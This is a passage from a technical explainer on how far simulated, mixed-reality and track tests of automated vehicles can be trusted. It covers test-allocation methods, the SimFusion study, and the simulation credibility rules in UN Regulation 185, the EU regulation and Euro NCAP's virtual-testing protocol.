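| End-to-end, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

Mixed reality had the same number of failures as the real environment in every row. For the end-to-end system, simulation produced false alarms on the hard course and missed every failure in the new room. Using a real car with simulated images didn't remove the false alarms, because the network had learned from real images and the simulated ones looked too different.

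The evidence of a difference between simulation and reality is strongest for the end-to-end system on the hard course. If both had the same failure rate, a split as extreme as five failures to none would occur less than 1% of the time. The modular results are less certain, because a difference at least as large as two versus four failures in eight runs would occur by chance about 60% of the time. Even where both results were 4 of 8, the true failure rates could differ substantially, since each result is consistent with a rate anywhere from 16% to 84%.

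The locations of the failures add some support. On the hard course, the modular system hit obstacles in the same place in reality and mixed reality, although it left the lane at slightly different points. With simulated sensor data, it hit a different obstacle.

Lambertenghi and colleagues see mixed reality as a practical compromise between realism and scale. It costs less than fully physical testing but is more expensive and harder to set up than simulation.

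### Where the errors came from

The group then gave the modular system the exact positions of the obstacles on the hard course. The real car passed all eight runs, compared with four of eight when it had to find the obstacles itself, so perception had caused the failures. Tests that send virtual objects to the planner also bypass perception, so they can miss failures like these.

To study actuation, the group sent identical commands to the real and simulated cars. The simulated car's left turn had a radius 45% smaller than the real car's. As expected, vehicle-in-the-loop testing removed that error because it used the real car. For braking, however, it was less accurate than simulation. The real car stopped in 18 centimetres, the simulated car in about 16, and the vehicle-in-the-loop car in about 23. At the measured speed of 0.43 m/s, a car covers the extra 5 centimetres in about 0.12 seconds,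 so a delay in the loop could explain the difference, but the experiment didn't establish the cause.

To assess perception, the group compared the sensor data with real recordings. On a scale where 1 means identical images, simulated images of obstacles scored 0.21 and mixed-reality images 0.93. Much of that improvement is automatic, because most of each mixed-reality image comes from the real camera.

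A better test is whether the virtual obstacle appears in the right place. The overlap between the real and virtual obstacles was 0.90 for a single obstacle 1.2 metres ahead, but only 0.42 for a pair to the left and right at the same distance. Poor alignment at the sides matters for road tests because a crossing pedestrian first appears there.

### What a small car can't show

A DonkeyCar doesn't reproduce the weight or suspension of a full-size car, so the size of its steering and braking errors can't be applied to one. The test setup also made mixed reality easier. The tracking cameras measured distances to within about 0.4 millimetres, far more accurately than satellite positioning does on an outdoor track. The obstacles stood still, so a late message couldn't make one appear in the wrong place, as it could with an oncoming car.

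The simulator wasn't fully photorealistic either, and simulation might have done better with a more realistic one. The group expects similar problems with full-size cars and industrial simulators, but to a different degree. The experiment gives good reason to test perception with real sensor data, but it doesn't show how often mixed reality would miss a failure on a real road.

### Measuring a full-size platform

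In *A Reliability Evaluation Methodology for X-in-the-Loop Simulation in Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, Oh, Cho and Yoo (2024) present a method for measuring the reliability of AD-VILS, a full-size vehicle-in-the-loop platform. Engineers run the same scenarios with the real car in physical surroundings and on the platform, then compare measurements such as speed over time.

They compare physical runs with each other to see how much the real test varies, platform runs with each other to see whether the platform is more repeatable, and physical runs with platform runs to see how closely the two agree.

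*XILS Credibility Assessment and Scenario Representativeness Methodology Based on Geometric Similarity Analysis* gives the formula for each comparison:

similarity = [*r* + (1 − *e*) + (1 − *g*)] ÷ 3

Here *r* is the correlation between the two signals, *e* is their total difference relative to the reference signal, and *g* combines errors in size and timing. If the platform always recorded a speed 5% too high, *r* would be 1, *e* and *g* would both be 0.05, and the score would be 0.97.

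The same work applied the approach to a real car on a proving ground with a virtual road and virtual traffic. It compared score patterns at different speeds and concluded that speed wasn't a dominant factor, so engineers could assess a scenario at one representative speed.

That would save track time, but similar scores can correspond to very different errors in metres. With braking at 8 m/s², a speed 5% too high adds 1.2 metres to the stopping distance from 50 km/h and 4.9 metres from 100 km/h, although the similarity score for speed is 0.97 in both cases. A platform accurate enough for a pedestrian test in town could still produce the wrong test result on a faster road.

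## Which tests should run in which environment?

Engineers want to run each test in the cheapest environment that gives results they can trust. Which environment that is depends on what the test is meant to find out as well as on the scenario. Giving the software a perfect list of surrounding objects, for example, is enough for some tests of planning but useless for testing perception.

Experts can assign a few dozen tests to environments by hand. Steimle and colleagues cite an estimate of 10³¹ possible test cases for one set of scenarios, which a reduction method cut to 120 million. They warn that these figures rest on many assumptions, but even 1% of the reduced set, 1.2 million test cases, would be far too many to assign by hand.

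### Assigning a test in eight steps

Steimle and colleagues assign each test to a specific combination of parts, because a label such as "hardware-in-the-loop" doesn't specify which tyre or camera model a bench uses. Their example is a motorway driving system that runs on its production control unit. The car is travelling at 120 km/h when a vehicle overtakes it at 130 km/h and cuts in 20 metres ahead. The engineers have a software simulation, a hardware bench with two models of the car's motion, and a test car.

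1. **Rule out set-ups that can't run the system under test.** The software simulation has no connection for a real control unit, so it drops out.
2. **Rule out parts that aren't valid for the scenario.** The engineers expect gentle braking of up to 2 m/s² and almost no steering. The simple single-track model is valid up to 6 m/s² of braking and 3 m/s² sideways, and the double-track model up to 8 m/s² in both directions. Both qualify.
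3. **Combine the remaining parts.** This gives three complete set-ups: the bench with either model, and the test car. Engineers also have to check that connecting the parts doesn't add errors, such as delays.
4. **Estimate the cost of each set-up.** Engineers choose criteria, such as time and money, and weight them. Here the totals are 3 for the bench with the simple model, 4 for the bench with the detailed model and 8 for the test car.
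5. **Choose the cheapest.** This is the bench with the simple model.
6. **Run the test.**
7. **Check whether any part left its valid range.** The car unexpectedly changes lanes instead of braking, and its sideways acceleration reaches 3.5 m/s². The simple model is valid only up to 3, so the result doesn't count, even if the car avoided a collision.
8. **Correct the requirement and return to step 2.** The simple model now drops out, and the engineers repeat the test with the detailed one.

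The check in step 7 is necessary because nobody knows in advance what the ADS will do. If engineers planned for extreme manoeuvres from the start, they would need the more computationally demanding model even for tests in which the car only brakes gently.

Step 2 is the weak point. Steimle and colleagues made up the valid ranges in their example, and they note that engineers have no generally accepted way to measure such ranges for most models, including sensor models, or for several models connected together. Strictly speaking, an automated version of the method would have to reject every model whose range nobody has established objectively. Until such measurements exist, the method still relies on expert judgement, which it helps to organise.

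### Assigning the pedestrian crossing

The same ranges and costs can be applied to the crossing pedestrian. The system under test is again a production control unit, and the car approaches at 40 km/h.

| Version of the test | What the set-up must reproduce | Cheapest valid set-up | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian visible from far away | Braking at 3 m/s² | Bench with simple model | 3 |
| Pedestrian steps out late | Braking at 7 m/s² | Bench with detailed model | 4 |
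| Pedestrian steps out later still, on a road with excellent grip | Braking at 9 m/s² | Test car and dummy | 8 |
| Pedestrian in a dark coat at night | The camera image | Test car and dummy, unless someone has validated the camera model for dark clothing | 8 |

If the car brakes late in the first version and its deceleration reaches 6.5 m/s², the engineers have to repeat the test with the detailed model, because the simple one is valid only up to 6 m/s².

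Sometimes no set-up qualifies. A test might need a pedestrian to lean forward before stepping out, which the available dummy can't do, and a speed too dangerous for a volunteer. The engineers then have to build a better dummy or model, or settle for a narrower question.

### The SUNRISE project

The EU-funded research project SUNRISE developed a framework for assessing the safety of automated vehicles. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research results, its method covers selecting scenarios and allocating them to virtual, hybrid and physical tests. The project's CORDIS entry, *Safety assUraNce fRamework for connected, automated mobIlity SystEms*, lists one report on the initial allocation and another on "dynamic" allocation.

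Skoglund and colleagues, working within SUNRISE, turned the initial allocation of tests to environments into a comparison that a computer can make. Engineers use the same format, with about 300 settings for the road, weather and other conditions, to describe what a test requires and what each environment offers. They add ratings from 1 (low) to 3 (high) for hazard mitigation, test complexity, environment realism and closeness to the production system.

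A program then compares the two descriptions setting by setting. An environment qualifies only if it meets every requirement.

The group's example is a truck that reverses into a loading bay while a fixed camera watches for people behind it. The system works only in daytime, and a low sun can dazzle the camera. The CARLA simulator lets engineers set the sun's position, but the group didn't trust it to reproduce glare. They therefore rated CARLA 2 for closeness to the production system in most conditions, but 1 when the sun is no more than 10 degrees above the horizon and its compass direction is between 116 and 136 degrees. For a test with the sun in that area, the program rejected CARLA and accepted a scale-model truck with a real camera.

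Rating CARLA separately for each test is more useful than giving the whole simulator a single rating, because tests with a high sun can still run in it. But the program applied a rule that someone had already written, so if nobody had known about the glare problem, CARLA would have kept its rating of 2 in every test.

The group acknowledges that the comparison also has a technical flaw. For numbers, it checks only that the required value is no higher than the one offered. A test at −20 °C would therefore match a facility that operates from 0 to 40 °C, because −20 is less than 40.

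Skoglund and colleagues deliberately leave out cost and scheduling, so their program finds every qualifying environment but does not choose among them. Testers could make that choice using steps 4 and 5 of Steimle and colleagues' method.

Skoglund and colleagues also recommend repeating a test in a more reliable environment if it comes close to the limits of the first environment's validated range. In the pedestrian example, braking at 5.9 m/s² is within the simple model's limit of 6 m/s², but close enough that repeating the test with the detailed model would be sensible.

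In *Demonstrating a Scenario-Based Safety Assurance Framework in Practice*, Skoglund, Thorsen and colleagues applied the SUNRISE framework to automated truck parking, using simulation, model-scale trucks and full-size trucks. Low-speed parking in a closed yard is a favourable case because engineers can stage much of it physically, which would be harder for a busy city street.

### The testing funnel

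Many developers simulate a huge number of scenarios, then repeat the most dangerous ones on a track. Awasthi and colleagues describe how the German project PEGASUS did this for motorway driving, using extensive simulation to find dangerous parameter ranges and track tests to check them.

The funnel works well for confirming faults because it saves scarce track time for scenarios that are likely to reveal them. But if one stage misses a failure, the next stage won't test for it.

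Suppose the first stage of testing gives the planner a perfect object list, the second uses simulated camera images, and the third is a track. A pedestrian in a dark coat is always on the object list, so the car stops in time and the engineers drop the scenario. They therefore never run it in the camera simulation, which might have shown that the car fails to detect the pedestrian.

These losses compound. If each of two virtual stages forwards 80% of the scenarios in which the real car would fail, only 64% reach the track (0.8 × 0.8), and better track equipment can't recover the other 36%.

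Engineers can avoid some of these losses by choosing the first environment based on what they want to test. For example, a test of whether the camera detects dark clothing should skip the object-list stage. But this works only for weaknesses they already know about.

The funnel also provides little information about ordinary driving. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) recommends testing common scenarios as well as challenging ones, to learn how the system performs across its ODD. Awasthi and colleagues argue that testing only the most critical situations may be enough to approve an established system, but that a self-driving system still in development also needs continual simulation of everyday driving.

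### Random checks of simulated passes

The simplest remedy is to reserve some track time for re-running a random sample of simulated passes, as described earlier. These re-runs measure how far engineers can trust a simulated pass, and they can also reveal failures that nobody suspected.

If a share *m* of simulated passes would fail on the track, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one is:

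1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ

If *m* is 3%, the chance of finding at least one missed failure is 31% with 12 random checks and 95% with 100. A team that completes 48 track runs a day could use 12 for random checks and 36 for suspected failures, and would reach 100 random checks in nine days.

When a check finds a missed failure, the engineers should look for the cause before continuing. If the simulator omitted glare, for example, the result of every low-sun test passed in simulation is doubtful, and the engineers can move all the low-sun tests to a more realistic environment.

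### Choosing passes by uncertainty

In most runs of a random check, the car passes the scenario again. In the scaled-car experiment described earlier, Stocco and colleagues did better by choosing the simulated passes in which the neural network had been most uncertain. They found 21 of 25 missed failures with about half the runs.

The group also considered the steering angle and the car's distance from the centre of the lane, but neither was useful for choosing tests, because a car can drive neatly in simulation and still be close to failure on the track.

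However, the group chose the best of the three measures using the same tests it used to report the result, so the method may do less well on new tests. It also requires access to the network and many predictions for each image, 64 in the simulated runs. A network can also be wrong even when its uncertainty is low. If the simulated images never contain glare, the uncertainty measured on them will not reflect it. Some random checks are therefore still necessary.

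### Feeding road incidents back into simulation

Public roads reveal failures that engineers didn't think to test for. Op den Camp and de Gelder's framework includes monitoring after release, so that developers notice early when a vehicle responds differently than its tests suggested.

For the flooded road in San Antonio, engineers could first rebuild the incident in simulation and run the software version that drove into the water. If the simulated car also drives in, they can vary the speed, water depth and lighting to find out how widespread the fault is, then use those scenarios to test the fix.

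If the simulated car stops, the simulator does not reproduce the known failure, perhaps because its water is too easy to recognise. Testing the fix there would be pointless, because the faulty software already passes. The engineers need to improve the water model first or move the tests to a flooded track.

The SUNRISE project's online platform, described by CORDIS, could help spread such lessons. Users can search several scenario databases, allocate the scenarios to test environments and manage the results in one place. But monitoring can't replace the other two remedies, because it may reveal a blind spot only after a harmful incident on the road.

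### SimFusion: choosing between two simulators

Testers also have to choose between low- and high-fidelity simulators. A low-fidelity simulator typically gives the driving software perfect data about surrounding objects and uses simple equations for the car's motion. A high-fidelity simulator models the sensors and physics in more detail but takes longer to run.

*SimFusion* describes a system that makes this choice separately for every scenario. It first learns where a fast and a detailed simulator agree:

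1. Engineers run a sample of scenarios in both simulators and label each one "agree" or "disagree", depending on whether the verdicts match. The project used 592 scenarios across its experiments.
2. They train a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, to estimate the probability of agreement from the scenario's parameters, such as the speed of the car and the pedestrian.
3. They set a threshold, in this case 0.8.

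A search program then generates new scenarios. If the estimated probability of agreement is above 0.8, the scenario runs in the fast simulator; otherwise, it runs in the detailed one. The search uses the results from both to create more dangerous scenarios. Engineers later confirm every failure from the fast simulator in the detailed one.

The project tested two driving systems that research groups also use on real vehicles, Autoware Mini and the motion planner FrenetiX. For Autoware Mini, the detailed simulator was CARLA with simulated lidar. For FrenetiX, the detailed simulator was BeamNG.tech and the fast one was CommonRoad, which is two-dimensional. The fast simulators were only 1.8 to 4 times as fast as the detailed ones.

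The fast and detailed simulators agreed in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware and 62.3% for FrenetiX. Nearly all of that agreement was on passes, and both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios. *SimFusion* states that the fast simulators missed failures more often than they raised false alarms, but its precision and recall figures imply the opposite. Whichever is correct, no more than about a quarter of the failures in one simulator also occurred in the other.

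### More failures in the same time

The emergency-braking experiment closely resembles the running example. A pedestrian crosses a straight road, and the search varies the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the distance at which the pedestrian starts walking. A test fails if the car comes too close to the pedestrian while still moving. The table gives the average number of confirmed failures over six runs.

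| Scenario | Time per run | Fast simulator only | Detailed simulator only | Surrogate model | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 3 hours | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Another car cuts in | 2.5 hours | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Lane change in traffic | 6 hours | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

The times don't include confirming the failures afterwards, which adds work for any method that uses the fast simulator.

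In the emergency-braking case, SimFusion improved on the detailed simulator alone mainly because 60% of its tests ended in a confirmed failure, compared with 21%. Speed explains little of the improvement, since SimFusion ran 410 tests on average, compared with 360, and still sent 59% of them to the detailed simulator.

Many of those failures may have the same cause, so the project also sorted them into groups with similar features. In emergency braking, SimFusion found examples from 94% of the groups, compared with 60% for the detailed simulator alone. But SimFusion's failures were more concentrated in a few groups. Finding 247 failures instead of 76 therefore doesn't mean finding three times as many faults.

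### How much does the classifier help?

The classifiers had F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1, of 0.87 for emergency braking and 0.75 for the lane change. If agreement was the result to detect, these scores aren't evidence of much skill, because a program that always predicted agreement would score about 0.88 and 0.77 at the overall agreement rates.

SimFusion found 17% more failures for Autoware and 22% more for FrenetiX than a version that picked the simulator at random, so the classifier helps. But the lane-change result implies that random selection found about 36 failures, compared with 16 for the detailed simulator alone and 44 for SimFusion. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from using two simulators, not from the classifier.

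The classifier also has to save more time than its training takes. Collecting the paired results for Autoware took 7.4 hours. Spread over six emergency-braking runs, this raises the average time per confirmed failure from 44 to 62 seconds. Over a single run, the average would be about 152 seconds, slightly worse than the 142 seconds for the detailed simulator alone. The classifier saves time overall from the second run, provided that changes to the driving software don't make it out of date.

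### Surrogate models

A surrogate model predicts the outcome of a test from its parameters, so engineers can skip the simulation. The one in the table predicts how dangerous a scenario will be, with a margin of error. Suppose a test fails if the car comes within 1 metre of the pedestrian. If the model predicts a closest distance of 3 metres, give or take 1, every distance in that range is a pass, and the program accepts the prediction. If it predicts 1.5 metres, give or take 1, the test could pass or fail, so the program runs the detailed simulator.

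The surrogate method worked fairly well for emergency braking but badly when another car cut in. In the cut-in scenarios, it assessed 825 scenarios per run, compared with 320 for the detailed simulator alone, but found fewer failures.

*SimFusion* argues that a surrogate's task is harder than the agreement classifier's, because a surrogate has to predict the combined behaviour of perception, planning, control and traffic, while the classifier only has to predict whether two verdicts will match. Awasthi and colleagues add that a surrogate is limited by its training data and may be inaccurate when behaviour is strongly non-linear, such as a sudden switch from braking to swerving.

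The two methods also differ in what happens after a wrong prediction. When a surrogate is confidently wrong, nobody simulates the scenario, whereas a scenario that SimFusion's classifier gets wrong still runs in the fast simulator, which may or may not catch the failure. Awasthi and colleagues' own search is safer in this respect because it uses a surrogate only to choose the next scenario and takes every verdict from a simulation. A bad prediction therefore wastes a run but can't create a false pass.

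### Missed failures and the choice of reference

SimFusion, like the funnel, can miss failures in scenarios that pass the first stage. In a sample of scenarios that had passed in the fast simulator, 20% of those for emergency braking and 16% of those for the lane change failed in the detailed one. These shares would be lower in ordinary traffic because the search is designed to produce dangerous scenarios, but missed failures on that scale would dominate any estimate of the overall failure rate. A threshold above 0.8 would catch some of the missed failures by sending more scenarios to the detailed simulator, but testing would be slower.

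All of these comparisons use another simulator as the reference rather than a road test. A failure counts as "confirmed" if it also occurs in CARLA or BeamNG.tech, but a real car might avoid it. Two simulators can also agree because they share the same error. The classifier will then learn to predict agreement and send those scenarios to the fast simulator.

Engineers could train the same kind of classifier to predict agreement between a simulator and a track. At 48 runs a day, 592 physical tests would take about 12 days, or 37 if they ran each test three times to allow for variation. They would have to leave out scenarios that are too dangerous or complex to stage, so the training data would include no physical results for the cases where a wrong verdict matters most.

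## When do regulators and rating bodies accept simulated results?

A manufacturer can check its simulator against its own track tests, but an approval authority or rating body starts with only the results that the manufacturer submits. To decide whether to trust them, it can examine how the manufacturer built and checked the simulator, or repeat some of the simulated tests with a real car. The UN and EU rules for automated driving rely mostly on the first approach, and Euro NCAP mostly on the second.

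### What a credibility assessment examines

A credibility assessment is a documented judgement that a simulation toolchain is good enough for a stated use. The toolchain is everything that turns a scenario into a verdict, including the models of the car, its sensors and the road, and the programs that connect them. Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues (2026), in *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough*, define credibility as confidence in a model for a specific purpose, based on independent evidence. They call the judgement subjective because no precise measurement can determine it. Even a fairly inaccurate simulator can be credible if its users know the size of its errors and allow for them.

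A manufacturer that wants to use simulation to show that its car stops for a crossing pedestrian must first state the scope, such as an adult pedestrian in daylight on dry asphalt, with the car at up to 60 km/h. A night-time result from the same simulator would be outside that scope and would not count as evidence.

Verification checks whether a simulation program solves its own equations correctly. A car braking at 8 m/s² from 40 km/h should stop in 7.7 metres. A program that updates the car's position every 0.1 seconds, using the speed at the start of each step, gives 8.3 metres because it ignores the slowing within the step. With steps of 0.01 seconds, it gives 7.8 metres.

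Validation compares the simulation with physical tests, which have to be different from the ones engineers used to tune the model. If they adjusted the simulated brakes until the simulation matched ten track runs, those runs can't also show that the model is right.

Uncertainty in a simulation's inputs affects how far a simulated pass can be trusted. If track measurements show that a car brakes at between 7 and 9 m/s², its stopping distance from 40 km/h is between 6.9 and 8.8 metres. Suppose the simulated car brakes at 8 m/s² and stops 1 metre short of a pedestrian. This is not a clear pass, because at 7 m/s² the car would need another 1.1 metres and would hit the pedestrian.

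Version control ties each result to the versions of the simulator, models and driving software that produced it. If a supplier changes the tyre model after validation, someone has to repeat the validation or show that the change doesn't matter. Staff competence matters too, because a sound simulator still produces wrong results if an engineer loads dry-road tyre data for a wet-road test.

The assessor then weighs all this against the intended use. A brake model with a 5% error may be accurate enough for choosing which scenarios to run on a track, but not for serving as the only evidence that the car stops in time.

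### What the UN rules require

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-rules forum, WP.29, adopted two regulations on automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals, and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 under a 1998 agreement that includes the US.

A manufacturer can't satisfy either draft just by passing a fixed set of simulated tests. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the draft GTR centres on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative told WP.29 in March that both drafts rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring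 after release than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

Manufacturers have to support the safety case with simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and their test environments have to meet credibility criteria, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*.

Under Regulation 185, as quoted in Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, assessors check whether the "combined coverage" of virtual, track and real-world tests is sufficient to support the safety case. Coverage is how fully the tests represent the situations the vehicle will meet in its ODD and at its limits. The manufacturer has to choose a way to measure coverage, set a target and explain both. Foretellix takes this to mean that a gap in one test environment needs either a justification or evidence from another environment.

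Foretellix, which sells software that measures coverage, claims that miles driven don't count as evidence. The paragraphs it quotes don't fully support this, because they include real-world tests. Good coverage also doesn't guarantee a low failure rate, since a manufacturer could test every type of junction in the ODD with a simulator that misses 3% of the failures at each one.

### Documented limits and confirmatory tests

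An amendment to the GTR proposed two weeks before the vote would require manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists it as a proposal. The archive's summary of the late changes to Regulation 185 includes no equivalent, so the GTR and the regulation may differ on this point.

The same amendment clarified which provisions apply when an authority carries out or requires confirmatory track tests, which check the manufacturer's evidence. In a note from April 2026, the European Commission explained how assessors might choose scenarios for these tests under Regulation 185, using the description of the ADS, its ODD and the claims in the safety case. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the note also allows confirmatory tests in simulation, which should stay within the toolchain's scope and capability.

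An assessor who runs a confirmatory test in the manufacturer's own simulator can find out whether the manufacturer misreported a result or skipped an awkward scenario. But if the simulator overestimates how well the brakes work, the assessor's run will contain the same error, and only a physical test or a simulator with independently built models could reveal it.

Assessors may also notice that a scenario is missing. In April, SAE, a standards body for vehicle engineers, proposed that assessors could then ask for more evidence and vary the scenarios the manufacturer had already tested, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

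### When the rules take effect

The UN (2026) notified governments of Regulation 185 on 30 July 2026, which started a six-month objection period. Unless more than one-fifth of the agreement's members object, the regulation takes effect around 30 January 2027. This is later than UN News reported, as it said the regulation would probably enter into force about a month after the vote. Members that object, or that give notice that they won't apply it yet, aren't bound on the January date.

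The GTR exists, but it doesn't bind manufacturers directly. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each member of the 1998 agreement is expected to start bringing all or part of a GTR into its national rules, or to give written reasons if it decides it can't. In July, NHTSA began collecting comments for an update of its voluntary guidance on automated driving. The update may include chapters on safety cases and advanced testing methods, and the comment period runs until July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that China told a UN working party in January that its own regulation builds on the draft GTR and adds more detailed provisions.

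Parts of the UN text still need work. A September 2026 paper from the UK found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching instructions for assessors, and that some of the instructions don't correspond to any requirement. The European Commission listed items on testing and credibility for the next phase of drafting, including how to generate evidence for a safety case. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, describes the rules as the beginning of an evolving framework "rather than the definitive validation of this technology".

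### The EU regulation

The EU's rules for driverless vehicles, which have applied since 2022, include a credibility assessment for virtual toolchains. Barbedienne and colleagues describe this assessment as covering the team's experience, the supporting evidence and traceable documentation. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has published technical guidance on how to carry it out.

The March 2026 amendment did not change that assessment. It mainly concerns automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself and returns to its user. The European Commission had limited driverless vehicles to 1,500 registrations a year per type, and the new requirements are a step toward approving valet-parking cars in unlimited numbers.

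Valet parking is unusually easy to test physically. The car drives at no more than 30 km/h, and braking at 8 m/s² stops it from that speed in 4.3 metres. The amendment lists basic scenarios, including one that places the smallest object the car should detect at eight types of location, such as behind a curve and at the bottom of a ramp. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria. A robotaxi's ODD contains far too many situations for such a list, so its approval depends much more on whether the authority trusts the simulation results.

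### Replacing physical tests in other UN rules

Most UN vehicle rules cover narrower functions than Regulation 185 and prescribe physical tests, but some have recently begun to allow simulation as an alternative. WP.29 adopted a change that allows simulation for emergency braking in cars, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2024). A working party approved the same change for lorries and buses in June 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R131* (2025). The UN rule on driver control assistance systems, which help with steering and speed while the driver stays responsible, has an annex on the credibility of virtual toolchains.

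France wants a common approach to simulation instead of separate wording in each rule. It proposed a general guideline in November 2025, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *RE3* (2025), and held a workshop in May 2026. Most participants wanted to start from the new automated-driving text rather than the emergency-braking rule, and to keep simulation as an alternative to physical testing, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026).

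By the autumn, the discussion included a joint UK and European Commission proposal, derived from Regulation 185, and a "multi-layer" approach from OICA, the international association of vehicle manufacturers. GlobalAutoRegs lists unresolved issues, including the qualifications authorities need, the levels of credibility, and how to handle uncertainty and safety margins.

When a rule has a fixed limit, an authority that accepts simulated results will probably need to set a margin for simulator error. Suppose a rule allowed an impact at up to 20 km/h, and a simulator predicted impact speeds to within 3.6 km/h. A car with a simulated impact at 19 km/h might really hit at 22.6 km/h. To rule that out, the authority would have to require a simulated result of 16.4 km/h or less. A manufacturer with a less accurate simulator would need a larger margin, and so would have a reason to improve the simulator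 or run the physical test.

### How Euro NCAP checks a simulation

Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving & Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025) sets out a procedure that combines a manufacturer's simulations with independent track tests. Version 1.00, dated March 2025, took effect in January 2026. Using it is optional, and it works like this:

1. The manufacturer describes its simulation, models and sensors, and compares some simulated runs with its own physical tests.
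2. It uses simulation to predict how the car will perform in each cell of the test grid. For the basic pedestrian crossing, a cell is one combination of car speed and impact point.
3. After receiving the predictions, Euro NCAP chooses some cells at random.
4. The manufacturer sends the simulated data for those cells, and Euro NCAP tests the real car in the same ones.
5. A server compares each simulated run with the physical one. If too few match, the manufacturer may simulate again.

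The random choice of cells comes after the predictions, so a manufacturer can't tune its simulation to a few known tests. The chosen cells can include simulated passes, which engineers have to repeat physically to find failures the simulation missed.

Euro NCAP uses two kinds of measurement to decide whether a pair matches. One is the ISO score, which compares the car's acceleration over time in the two runs. A score of 1 means the curves are the same, and Euro NCAP requires at least 0.5. That is lenient, because scores up to 0.58 count as "poor" under ISO/TS 18571, the standard that defines the score.

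The other consists of differences between individual results, with these limits:

| Type of test | Start of emergency braking | Collision warning | Impact speed | Other limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | ±0.2 s | ±0.2 s | ±1 m/s | Remaining distance, ±1 m |
| Turning | ±0.2 s | ±0.2 s | ±1 m/s | – |
| Crossing | ±0.25 s | ±0.5 s | ±1 m/s | – |
| Lane keeping | – | – | – | Distance to lane edge, ±0.2 m |

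Euro NCAP measures both times as time to collision, the number of seconds left before the car would hit the target. All these limits and the ISO score of 0.5 appear in square brackets in the protocol because Euro NCAP still has to confirm them with more data.

### What the limits allow

The limit on impact speed is strict when the car almost stops in time. With braking at 8 m/s², a car that hits the dummy at 1 m/s needed only 6 more centimetres to stop. The limit is looser at higher impact speeds, because the difference between hitting at 10 m/s and 11 m/s is 1.3 metres of braking.

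It also treats some missed failures as matches. If a car that stops in time counts as having an impact speed of zero, the simulated car can stop just short of the dummy while the real one hits it at 3 km/h, and the two results are still within the limit.

When the simulated and real cars both stop in a crossing test, the criteria don't cover their remaining distance to the pedestrian. The cars may start braking up to 0.25 seconds apart, which is 2.8 metres of travel at 40 km/h. The simulated car could therefore stop 3 metres from the pedestrian and the real one 20 centimetres away.

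In the extended range of tests, only the ISO score applies, and it leaves out timing almost entirely. Before calculating the score, the server shifts one curve in time so that emergency braking starts at the same moment in both. This is sensible for comparing how hard the cars brake, but if the simulated car starts braking half a second too early at 60 km/h, it does so 8.3 metres too soon, and the score may hardly change.

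### The 75% rule

Euro NCAP rejects the simulation for a cluster, such as frontal crossing tests, if fewer than 75% of its physical checks in that cluster meet the criteria. How reliably this rule catches a poor simulation depends on the number of checks. The table assumes that each cell has the same chance of matching, independently of the others.

| Share of all cells that would match | Chance of acceptance with 8 checks | Chance of acceptance with 20 checks |
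|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96% | 99% |
| 75% | 68% | 62% |
| 60% | 32% | 13% |

With eight checks, a simulation that is wrong in four cells out of ten still has almost a one in three chance of acceptance. More checks would lower that chance but require more of the track time that simulation is meant to save.

The rule also counts every mismatch equally. Euro NCAP would accept a simulation that is too pessimistic in a quarter of the cells or one that is too optimistic in a quarter of them, although only the second overstates the car's safety.

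A manufacturer whose simulated results are rejected may improve its model and simulate again. If it compares the new model with the same physical runs, better agreement is weak evidence, because the manufacturer already knew those results when it revised the model. The virtual testing protocol doesn't specify whether Euro NCAP has to choose new cells for the second attempt.

### What perfect perception leaves out

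Euro NCAP lets manufacturers assume perfect perception. Under its definition, every object has a 100% probability of existing and appears in the simulation once sensors with an idealised field of view would have classified it. The virtual sensors must have the same position, range and viewing angles as the real ones, so the simulated car can't react to a pedestrian outside the camera's view.

After that, the simulated car never loses track of the pedestrian. The simulation therefore can't reveal missed or late detections, which is also the main weakness of the perfect object lists described earlier.

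The physical checks use real sensors, so they can expose some of these problems. If the real car detects the dummy late in one of the chosen cells, it brakes late, and the physical result may not match the prediction. Predictions for the other cells are accepted without a physical check. Suppose the camera struggles only at 60 km/h when the dummy is near the edge of the car's path. If Euro NCAP chose six of the 30 cells in the pedestrian grid at random, it would miss that cell 80% of the time.

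The protocol calls for an algorithm "similar" to the one in the car and allows simplified vehicle dynamics, so a simulation can pass even if its software and dynamics differ from the car's.

This protocol mainly assesses emergency braking in a car with an attentive driver, where these concessions are easier to defend. An ADS has to detect every relevant pedestrian by itself, so a simulation with perfect perception would support a claim about a driverless car's planning and braking, but the safety case would need separate evidence about perception.

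### Declarations instead of checks

Barbedienne and colleagues compared five ways of assessing credibility, including the EU's:

| Framework | How it works | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
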